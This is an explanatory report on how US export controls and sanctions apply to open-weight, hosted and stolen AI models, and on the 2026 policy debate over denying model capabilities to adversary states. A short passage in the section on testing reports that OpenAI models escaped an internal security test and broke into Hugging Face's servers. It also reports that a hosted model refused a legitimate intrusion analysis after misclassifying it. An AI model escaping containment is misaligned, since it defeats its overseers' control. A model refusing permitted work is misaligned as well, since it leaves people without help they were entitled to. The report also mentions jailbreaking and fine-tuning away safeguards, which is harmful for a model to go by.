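# Sanctions, Export Controls and the Spread of AI Models to Adversary States

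## How AI models cross borders and which laws apply

Export controls are government rules on what people and companies may send abroad or hand over to foreigners. Cremean (2026) defines US export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across the border. Under sanctions, a government forbids its own citizens and companies to deal with a named person, firm or country, and freezes any property that party holds within the government's reach. Since October 2022, the United States has widened its export controls on advanced chips to limit the AI that companies in China can build, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

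A finished AI model is a computer file, so unlike a chip, it does not have to be physically shipped, and a person can use it from another continent without having a copy. Governments and their critics therefore disagree about whether export controls and sanctions can stop adversary states (for the United States, chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) from exploiting capable models.

### Weights, open-weight models and hosted models

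A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture, which sets out how the numbers work together, make up the entire functioning model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, alter and copy the model.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, and that users can bypass its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training) or jailbreaking (writing prompts that defeat the safeguards).

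Other developers keep the weights on computers they own or rent and offer a hosted model. The user sends a question over the internet, through an app or a programming interface (API), and receives an answer. The provider can record the exchange, refuse the request or close the account.

A hostile state would rather have a model's weights, which would let it run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. But hosted access may be enough for many purposes, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The article reports that Law Reform Institute staff tested publicly available models from four leading US developers by asking plain questions, without jailbreaks. Working with a specialist in arms-export rules, the staff found that every model produced information in at least one category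 of defence equipment that would probably count as controlled technical data. Nobody built anything from the answers, so their accuracy is unknown.

### Five routes to a model's abilities

Downloading an open-weight model is the cheapest way to get one across a border. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can block this, and only before publication. A website can take the file down later, but people keep the copies they already have. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control at publication but argues that export controls can still work at chokepoints where an adversary state needs something that others can withhold.

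The provider of a hosted model can refuse each request, but it is hard to know who is making it. Users can falsify their location and hide their identity, as Just Security notes, and those in restricted countries have good reason to do so.

In distillation, someone with hosted access to a model sends it a massive number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The provider can interrupt this only while the questions are coming in, because the copier keeps the answers even if the accounts are later closed. To do so, the provider has to distinguish the questions from an ordinary business customer's heavy use. Harvard Law Review reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models in this way.

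A state can also steal the weights of a hosted model, through a break-in or an employee. Security staff at the developer, and at any cloud company that stores the file, have to stop the theft before a copy leaves their systems. Because the owner still has the original, it may not notice the theft for some time. Courts and governments can punish the thief, but they cannot erase the copy.

The slowest route is to train a model at home, which takes engineers, data and a very large number of advanced chips. Many more companies can block this route: chip designers, chip manufacturers, suppliers of factory equipment, distributors and data centre operators. The time to block purchased chips is before delivery. Rented chips stay in somebody else's data centre, often in a third country, and the operator can end the service at any time during the contract. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's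 Bureau of Industry and Security gave the growth of this kind of remote access as its reason for a new rule on computing power (BIS, 2026).

A shortage of chips hampers a state on every route to an AI model except the use of a hosted one, where the provider supplies the computing power. Downloaded or stolen weights are useless without chips to run them on, and anyone who copies a model needs chips to train the copy.

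### The Export Administration Regulations

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover civilian items, including those that also have military uses. The State Department administers separate rules for weapons and defence data.

An exporter must first determine whether an item is "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Part 734*, the term covers everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods. A foreign-made product is generally covered if controlled American components make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. For certain high-performance computers and chip-making machines, there is no minimum share. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, an item made abroad can be subject to the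 EAR because the factory used specified American technology or equipment, even if the item contains no American parts. These rules extend US law to advanced chips that a foreign factory makes for a foreign customer. Most published information and software is not subject to the EAR, which is an important exclusion for open-weight models.

The second question is whether this particular transaction needs a licence. Even for items subject to the EAR, that depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

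BIS lists controlled items on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code, such as 3A090 for advanced computing chips. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most places without a licence. Model weights had their own entry, 4E091, under the AI Diffusion Rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. As of December 2026, no entry on the list is specific to model weights. If a US company wanted to send unpublished weights to an ordinary commercial customer in China, any licence requirement would probably have to come from the customer's identity, the intended use or a special order from BIS.

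US export rules sort destinations into groups, and the most important for AI is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in D:5, along with smaller states such as Haiti and Somalia. Macau is not in D:5, so rules on chips usually name it separately. The State Department decides which countries belong, so a diplomatic decision about arms sales can change who may receive AI chips. When the department lifted the embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, the D:5 restrictions on that country ended immediately, and BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) updated the printed table three months later.

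BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* describes several lists of recipients. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send a listed party the items specified in its listing, which may include every item subject to the EAR, even EAR99 items. The requirement generally applies whether the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. A separate list of military end users is not exhaustive, so exporters have to check for themselves whether an unlisted customer is one.

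End-use controls depend on how an item will be used. An exporter who knows that an item will help somebody make biological or chemical weapons needs a licence to send it to any country, however ordinary the item. Similar rules cover nuclear weapons, missiles and military intelligence. For these uses, BIS also controls what Americans do, so a US engineer may need a licence to give support abroad even if no American item is involved. Because these controls largely depend on what the exporter knows, an honest exporter whose customer hides the purpose well may have no reason to apply for a licence.

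BIS can also send an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a given item, customer or destination. The letter needs no public rule and takes effect immediately. Under BIS's general provisions for these controls, the company needs a licence to continue even a shipment that is already on its way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to require a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to two of its hosted models.

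### Exports that never leave the country

Under the EAR, an export is usually a shipment or transmission out of the United States. But a company also exports when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, broadly meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. BIS treats this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For AI developers, the rule matters first for their own staff, because many of their researchers are foreign nationals. Just Security recommends the measures that universities and defence contractors already use: staff screening, access limits and logs of who used which internal model.

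The same article shows that the rules for sharing controlled information depend on the recipient's nationality and location. Sending it to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, sending it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden outright. A hosted model answers all three within seconds and cannot reliably distinguish between them.

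Whether a hosted model's answers count as exports is unsettled. Under the EAR, technology is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives it in speech or writing. A user of a hosted model sees neither its weights nor its source code, and according to the Harvard Law Review, it would be a considerable stretch to call that a release of the model. An answer could still be controlled information itself, for example if it explained how to make a controlled radar component.

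The EAR also have a provision relevant to theft. Anyone who uses passwords, keys or similar "access information" to cause a release needs the same authorisation that an export to the recipient would need. A foreign intelligence service will not apply for authorisation, so in practice the provision is useful for prosecuting helpers and intermediaries. Because it requires authorisation only where an ordinary export would, the removal of the entry for model weights in November 2026 has probably weakened it. Laws against hacking and the theft of trade secrets still apply.

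### Sanctions on a party and controls on an item

Treasury sanctions rest mostly on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It gives the president broad authority to regulate economic transactions after declaring a national emergency, and it is central to the modern US sanctions system (Casey and Rennack, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions, and its main list is the Specially Designated Nationals list. When a party is on the list, Americans must freeze any of its property that is in the United States or in their possession, and they generally may not deal with the party at all (OFAC, *FAQ 91*).

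An export control on an item still applies after the item is sold. If a permitted buyer in one country wants to resell an advanced chip to China, the resale needs a licence too. A sanction applies to a party and covers almost everything that party might buy, sell, borrow or own.

The Entity List is an export control that names parties, as sanctions do, but it restricts only what others send them. Suppose BIS put a Chinese AI laboratory on the list. American firms would need a licence to ship it chips, but the listing alone would not stop them from buying its services or paying its invoices. If OFAC designated the laboratory, the payments would also have to stop, and banks outside the United States would probably become wary of it.

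OFAC's restrictions also extend automatically to any company at least half owned by blocked parties. BIS adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025 but suspended it within weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. In December 2026, a subsidiary that is not on the Entity List can therefore receive many items that its listed parent cannot.

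Sanctions also have limits. IEEPA's Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to control "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review, a hosted model and its answers arguably qualify. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of BIS's is-informed letter. But its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, while BIS's authority over such services is disputed.

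### What it would mean for a measure to work

People who argue about whether controls "work" often have different results in mind. There are at least four, and a measure can achieve one of them and miss the rest:

- **Denial**: the state does not gain the ability at all during the period that matters.
- **Delay**: it gains the ability, but later.
- **Higher cost**: it has to spend more money or skilled labour, or run a greater risk of discovery.
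- **Smaller scale**: it has the ability but can use it less. A state with downloaded weights and few chips might have a model read some of the messages it intercepts and leave the rest unread.

Each of the four results has to be compared with what would have happened without the measure, which is the main difficulty. Suppose a control stops a state from starting to use an American model in January. In April a developer elsewhere publishes the weights of an equally good model, and the state downloads them. The control has delayed the state by three months. If the other model had been available in January, the control would have caused no delay, however many accounts the American provider had closed. Counts of refused licences, seized shipments and banned users record what the authorities did but are weak evidence of any of the four results.

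Comparing a state's abilities before and after a control began does not help much in judging the control's effect. Models improve everywhere from year to year, so a state can be far more capable than it was when the control began and still be behind where it would have been without it.

The law already lets BIS remove or change a control when comparable items are available from foreign sources. But BIS does this item by item, and Just Security points out that the procedure was not designed for foreign AI models that can generate controlled information in many fields at once.

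Controls can also change what the adversary does. In 2024, Matthew Eitel wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis that China's industry was betting on open-source AI to build efficient models without the chips it could no longer buy. He also reported a worry that Chinese firms with free use of Western open models invest less in their own. Both accounts imply that Chinese firms develop substitutes faster under controls than without them, so an estimate that treats the adversary's own efforts as fixed will tend to overstate the controls' effectiveness.

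The table sets the five routes against the American tools as they stand in December 2026.

| Route | Last chance to block | Controls on the item | Controls on the recipient or use | Treasury sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | Before publication | Published weights are generally outside the EAR | Little effect on a public file | Can forbid dealings with a named developer or user; existing copies remain |
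| Using a hosted model | At each request | Disputed whether access is an export | Is-informed letter to the provider | Can forbid service to named parties, subject to the limit on informational materials |
| Distilling a hosted model | While the questions arrive | Disputed, as for hosted access | Entity List, once the copier is known | Designation of the copier |
| Stealing weights | Before the file leaves the developer's systems | No specific list entry since 19 November 2026 | Entity List, after the theft | Designation of the thief or buyer |
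| Training on bought or rented chips | Before delivery, or at any time during a rental | Licence for advanced chips to D:5 countries and some others | Entity List; since 19 November 2026, a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing power to D:5 or Macau companies | Designation of buyers and middlemen |

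## Four views on whether denial can work

In the summer of 2026, two disputes brought the question of denial into the general press. The first was over the Commerce Department's 12 June licence order to Anthropic, which covered the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lasted nearly three weeks. The second began on 16 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks. US officials accused Moonshot of copying an American model, which the company denies, and suggested several ways to restrict Chinese models in the United States.

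The June order kept American models from foreigners, whereas the July proposals would have kept Chinese models from Americans. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the July proposals "the puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". A ban on Chinese models in the United States takes nothing away from the Chinese state, so an argument against such a ban is not an argument against denial, although writers on all sides sometimes confuse the two.

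Most of the debate falls into four positions. They overlap, and some participants hold parts of more than one.

### Denial works where a gate remains

Khawam's argument about chokepoints sums up this position. Khawam advised on sanctions and export controls during more than a decade as a State Department lawyer, and now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, according to Just Security's author page. The fullest statement of the position comes from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, set it out on 27 July 2026. With the point about chokepoints added, the argument runs:

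1. The gravest danger is that an authoritarian government builds models more powerful than America's and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people.
2. China needs American chips to build such models, because models improve with the computing power that goes into training them and China can make only a limited number of advanced chips itself.
3. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese laboratories escape part of the shortage. It can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.
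4. Companies within reach of US law supply the chips, rent out computing power and run the hosted models, and they can refuse service.
5. Therefore the United States can keep China behind by withholding chips and stopping large-scale distillation, whether or not anyone publishes weights.

Amodei expects China to have capable models in any case and wants only to make them later and weaker than American ones. This argument has little to do with published weights. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. Amodei also rejects a ban on US businesses using open-weight models, arguing that legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones who misuse a model.

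The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which fails if China learns to make enough good chips, makes up for weaker chips by using more of them and more electricity, or gets American chips anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) warns that the US decision to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, gives Chinese developers high-end hardware they would otherwise lack. The conditions attached to the sales are hard to audit once the chips are in China. The institute also discusses the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress that aims to bring some foreign use of US-hosted computing power clearly within export control law. Providers would have to find out more about who their customers are.

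The institute points out that China can also restrict chip imports itself, by approving them selectively. Beijing has reportedly discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 to create demand for Chinese chips. If so, it is preparing for a time when it will not need better chips from abroad. That may shorten the period for which the second premise holds, though it does not refute it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here because Chinese open-weight models compete with its hosted models at much lower prices. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as heading for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars. *Regulate, Don't Ban* describes Anthropic's policy as an indirect way of eliminating its main open-source competitors. Amodei denies that protection from competition has ever been the goal. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but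 its estimate of what distillation is worth needs support from people who do not sell the model being copied.

Some analysts accept the controls but expect less of them. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting US leadership. Wessner would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

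### The most dangerous weights should stay unpublished

Other writers think the developer's choice to publish is the decision that matters. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sorts AI systems into tiers and argues that nobody should publish the weights of systems in the top tier.

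*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a developer should withhold a model's weights. Its contributors work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and, more surprisingly, for Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI's business depends on open release, so it has an interest in rules that restrict only the extreme cases.

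Put together, their case is this:

1. A developer can supervise or withdraw a hosted model, but it has no power over weights that somebody has downloaded.
2. Safeguards built into the weights do not last, because a user can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples.
3. A public release reaches every kind of user at once, and a licence that forbids military use does not stop an army.
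4. The last effective decision therefore comes before publication, and it has to take account of what the most capable user could do with the model after altering it.
5. If the result would be unacceptable, the developer should keep the weights private or, where the danger is smaller, release them in stages.

Tse and colleagues turn this into a procedure with three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights because it has judged the risk acceptable even for maliciously retrained versions. In the yellow zone, it can release the model in stages, limit access to vetted researchers, or offer an API while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it suspends release. The danger threshold is lower than for a hosted model, whose provider can still catch some misuse later. The threshold also depends on how well society can absorb the harm, so weights that are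 too dangerous to publish one year may be acceptable after defences improve.

Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 is their example of a staged release. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model under controlled conditions. Other users then gained access, including through an API, and Z.AI published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Özcan and colleagues suggest sharing more dangerous models the way medical databases such as UK Biobank share data, only with approved researchers who must meet security standards. Some researchers could also experiment on the developer's system without receiving the weights. The three authors accept that some future models may be too capable for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

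Dangerous capabilities are harder to deny to a state than to an ordinary criminal. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from people who download ready-made jailbreaks to organisations with computing power and expertise comparable to the developer's own. Running and retraining the largest models takes so much of both that the added risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced users, and hostile states are among the best resourced. One of the more durable safeguards is to remove hazardous material from the training data, since a user cannot recover knowledge the model never acquired. But a user can supply the missing information later, and a state with its own weapons scientists has plenty of it.

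One developer's restraint works only if other developers show the same restraint. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models in 2025 by retraining one to perform malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that the retrained version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released the original models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

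Withholding models also works better against some adversaries than others. If Z.AI holds back a model, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot download it, but the Chinese government has power over the company and could presumably obtain the model anyway. Withholding a model from China works only when developers outside China do it and Chinese developers have nothing equivalent.

### Controls on models fail and harm the countries that impose them

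Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, has the most signatures. Microsoft steered the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign, and Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

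The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that hosted models also fail and suffer break-ins, and that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation as a common technique, and want targeted legal and commercial measures against those who use it unlawfully.

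The letter does not mention China or chip controls. A company could sign it and still support a ban on chip sales to China, so the letter is weak evidence that industry thinks denial is futile. It does show broad opposition to limits on open release.

Many of the signatories would gain from the policy they recommend. The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if a handful of providers serve everybody. Microsoft sells access to closed models and also hosts open ones. Google and OpenAI have less to gain, since most of what they offer is closed.

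Several essays go further than the letter and attack the controls themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, wrote in Lawfare on 1 July, just after the government had withdrawn its order to Anthropic. Graylin is a fellow at Stanford and the Asia Society, and Rosenwasser is a former intelligence budget official who now heads a firm called Four Corners Analysis. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, writes from the International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre that approaches regulation through economics. Their combined case can be stated as follows:

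1. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, and comparable models exist outside American control, so a state that cannot get one model will use another.
2. Controls push the rival to develop its own technology faster, and China then gives the resulting models away.
3. When Washington cuts off a model overnight, foreign governments and companies learn not to depend on American AI.
4. American laboratories need foreign researchers, and those who defend computer systems need capable models. A control on foreign access takes the model away from both.
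5. Controls on models therefore cost an adversary little and the United States a great deal.

Supporters cite the end of the June order as evidence for the first premise. Cody (2026) writes in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. Several weaker models used together can also serve as a substitute. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that two security firms obtained results comparable to those of Anthropic's Mythos by running several older open-weight models in parallel.

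The events of that June are also relevant to the third premise. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could download and use across borders. The Japanese company Sakana AI promised customers "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard both as direct responses to the American decision.

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. Leading security staff at Nvidia, Adobe and other firms also asked the administration to lift the restrictions because they hindered work against cyberattacks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cyber leaders urge U.S. to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models* (2026).

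Amodei disputes the general claim that wide access favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could help an attacker make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence such as a vaccination campaign would take years even in the best case. The letter's signatories rely mainly on examples from computer security, where the balance may well differ from that in biology.

The second premise can support either side. Stout cites research finding that a 2007 American export rule cut imports of the targeted goods in the short term and led the affected Chinese firms to spend more on research and register more patents. Firms do not pay to replace something they can still easily buy, so the finding also implies that the rule had some effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of chip controls failed, citing the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, but they do not estimate how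 far the gap would have narrowed without the controls.

Opponents of controls on models also disagree with one another about controls on hardware. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) cites a Chinese model from June 2026, reportedly trained on Chinese-made chips, as a reason to doubt that controls on American semiconductors can solve the problem. Stout calls the chip restrictions expensive speed bumps, but thinks controls have the best chance of working on physical technology that governments can identify and isolate, and wants somebody to monitor the physical infrastructure. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, published in August 2026, accepts that controls on chip-making equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays. It argues, however, that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, and that limits on American open-weight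 models would send the world's developers to Chinese ones.

The August essay is close to Anthropic's position on chipmaking equipment. The remaining disagreement is partly about what a control has to achieve. A one-year delay can be enough for someone who fears a war during that year, but not for someone who wants the United States to set the world's technical standards for decades.

Stout does want access to hosted models controlled, with the provider in charge. The provider sees new accounts, payments, disguised connections and patterns of questions long before a regulator could, so it can usually prevent misuse at the lowest cost. Stout argues that if the government restricts competitors' open models instead, it shields the provider from the consequences of weak security and gives the provider less reason to improve.

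### Test every capable model and build defences against all of them

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face asked an American hosted model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis by running GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own machines.

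*Regulate, Don't Ban* uses the episode to argue for safety tests that apply to every highly capable model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes a similar case. MacCarthy teaches technology policy at Georgetown University. The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* adds the argument for defence, comparing AI to malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt, rather than to uranium. From these three:

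1. The danger of a model depends on what it can do and how it behaves. The developer's nationality is a poor guide to either, and so is the decision to publish the weights.
2. Testers can check a model for help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and a tendency to escape human control, both before and after release.
3. A government can admit to its market only models that pass, and can enforce this through the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them.
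4. Hostile states and criminals will obtain some dangerous models anyway, so hospitals, banks and power companies need protection whatever the export rules are.
5. The government should therefore apply one test to all capable models, exclude those that fail, and put its main effort into defence.

*Regulate, Don't Ban* gives two reasons to think such a scheme is feasible. The US standards agency NIST has already carried out a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, and China itself requires a government assessment before any company, domestic or foreign, offers a model to the Chinese public. The Chinese requirement shows that pre-release review is practical, but it is weaker evidence that tests can find dangerous abilities, because the assessment mainly covers political content.

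MacCarthy answers two standard objections. The first is that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can remove closed models' safeguards too, and that this is no reason to omit safeguards. Tse and colleagues have a better answer, to test the model after trying to remove its safeguards. The second objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a file that people around the world have already copied. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from Hugging Face or use them on servers at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach, so a ban would make the model as inconvenient to get as other illegal goods.

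That may well deter businesses and casual criminals, but it would hardly deter an intelligence service that already has the file and its own computers. MacCarthy concedes that computers, companies and customers outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem, and proposes cooperating with other countries, especially China, on a few narrow dangers such as biological weapons. Amodei, who also wants mandatory testing, agrees that it has to be global and thinks China may see it as in its own interest. Neither explains how the US and Chinese governments would check a model that either had secretly trained for its armed forces.

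Against a hostile state, therefore, the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Better defences reduce the damage the state can do with a model, rather than denying it the model, delaying it or making it more expensive. A government can pursue this aim alongside export controls. Defences help much less against uses inside the adversary's own borders, such as surveillance of its population, and domestic repression is one of the two outcomes Amodei fears most.

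Some supporters of testing would still treat Chinese models differently. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, recommends limiting the use of these models in critical areas such as defence systems and government networks. The version of the paper in Just Security warns that a rushed ban "is bound to fail". In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) recommends that the government treat safer American open-weight models as a national priority, so that users abroad have an alternative to Chinese ones.

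### Where the four views disagree on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much commercial loss a country should accept for a few months' lead. Much of the rest is about six questions that evidence can help answer.

1. How far does the law reach? If the US government cannot lawfully restrict published weights, developers have to hold back dangerous models voluntarily or Congress has to pass a new law. Stout notes that courts relied on the exemption for informational materials when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

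2. How good are the substitutes, and how soon can a state get them? The answer can differ between adversaries. A further Just Security essay, on blanket bans on software exports, suggests that China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller states and non-state groups rely more on open ones. The supply could also shrink. China proposed its own AI export controls in October 2026, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now.

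3. How tight are blocks on hosted access? Stout says that illicit access to American models is already widespread. If determined users nearly always get through, a block mostly burdens honest customers. If it stops large-scale use and leaves only a trickle, it may still be worthwhile.

4. How much does distillation give the copier? Anthropic's case requires the gain to be large enough to weaken the chip controls. If a Chinese laboratory could do nearly as well without copying, even a perfect block on distillation would achieve little.

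5. How firmly do limits on computing power hold a state back? Smuggling, rented chips, Chinese-made chips and more efficient training methods all loosen the limits, and the dispute is over how much.

6. What does blacklisting a developer do? In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. A listing might cost a laboratory chips, investors and foreign customers. It might also drive the laboratory towards Chinese suppliers while anyone can still download its models.

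## Whether the law can reach model weights that anyone may download

The most direct way to keep an open-weight model from an adversary state is to require its developer to get a licence before posting the weights. As of December 2026, US law generally requires no such licence. BIS could try to introduce one, but the constitution's protection of free speech may prevent it, and Treasury sanctions have a separate weakness against freely shared files. China, by contrast, has treated the open release of its most advanced models as an export since October 2026.

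### The published exclusion

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a public website, putting it in an open library or handing it out at a conference open to anyone interested is enough. Published material is not subject to the EAR, whatever its destination, recipient or use. If a developer publishes model weights this way, it needs no licence even when a Russian ministry or a company on the Entity List downloads them.

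The exclusion also covers the act of publishing. BIS has long told researchers that they need no licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, even if it describes controlled technology, because the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. A US company would probably need a licence to send its unpublished weights privately to a laboratory on the Entity List, but it would not need one to post the same weights publicly, even though that laboratory could then download them.

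Some releases do not count as publication. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, which is not unrestricted distribution. Somebody leaked the weights within days. Section 734.7 does not specify who has to make the material available, so it is unclear whether a leak counts as publication. It is also unsettled whether a licence that forbids certain uses, as many open-weight licences do, counts as a restriction on sharing the model further.

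BIS has already narrowed the exclusion twice. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless its source code is also public and, in certain cases, the developer has notified the government. Since 2020, ready-to-use files for making firearms on a 3D printer or machine tool have been subject to the EAR even when someone posts them openly. BIS can therefore amend the exclusion by regulation, without an act of Congress.

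### What the AI Diffusion Rule covered

The Biden administration chose not to add model weights to these exceptions in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule's entry for weights, 4E091, classed them as computer technology and covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computational operations. Exporters needed a licence for every country, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. The rule also covered weights that developers abroad had trained on certain American-designed chips.

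BIS exempted published weights at any size, reasoning that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since an adversary could download the better one. The entry would therefore have controlled less as published models became more capable.

The 10^26 threshold was well above the number of operations used to train the open-weight models of the day. Meta reported that its largest, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the limit. Operations are easy to count, but they measure the computation used in training and only roughly indicate what the model can do. A developer with more efficient methods could have trained a stronger model and stayed under the limit.

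Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the government abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The licence requirement never applied to published weights.

### What BIS could still do

Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. This is close to correct for weights that are already online, but overstated for weights that a US developer still keeps private.

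Unpublished weights in the United States are subject to the EAR, so BIS can require a licence for them by letter, as it did for Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of that letter's two legal grounds was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act. The section lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department can start by telling a single company that it needs a licence. Government agencies must first identify the technology, considering whether other countries are developing it and whether a control would slow American research. Sending someone a file of weights is a transfer of technology in the ordinary sense, so the section fits weights better than it fits access to a hosted model.

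Such a letter might still fail to stop an open release. It can require a licence only for items subject to the EAR, and posting the weights takes them outside the EAR. A developer could therefore argue that it may publish the weights even though it may not send them to a single foreign customer. BIS would presumably reply that the upload itself sends unpublished technology abroad, although its own guidance for researchers supports the opposite view.

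To remove the doubt, BIS could amend section 734.7 to add advanced model weights to its exceptions, alongside encryption software and firearm files. It could act quickly because export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public first. But the amendment would bind mainly developers in the United States, because weights that a company in Beijing trains and posts are not of US origin. BIS could claim authority over those weights if the company used American chips to train them, an approach the AI Diffusion Rule took, but it would still need some way to make the company obey.

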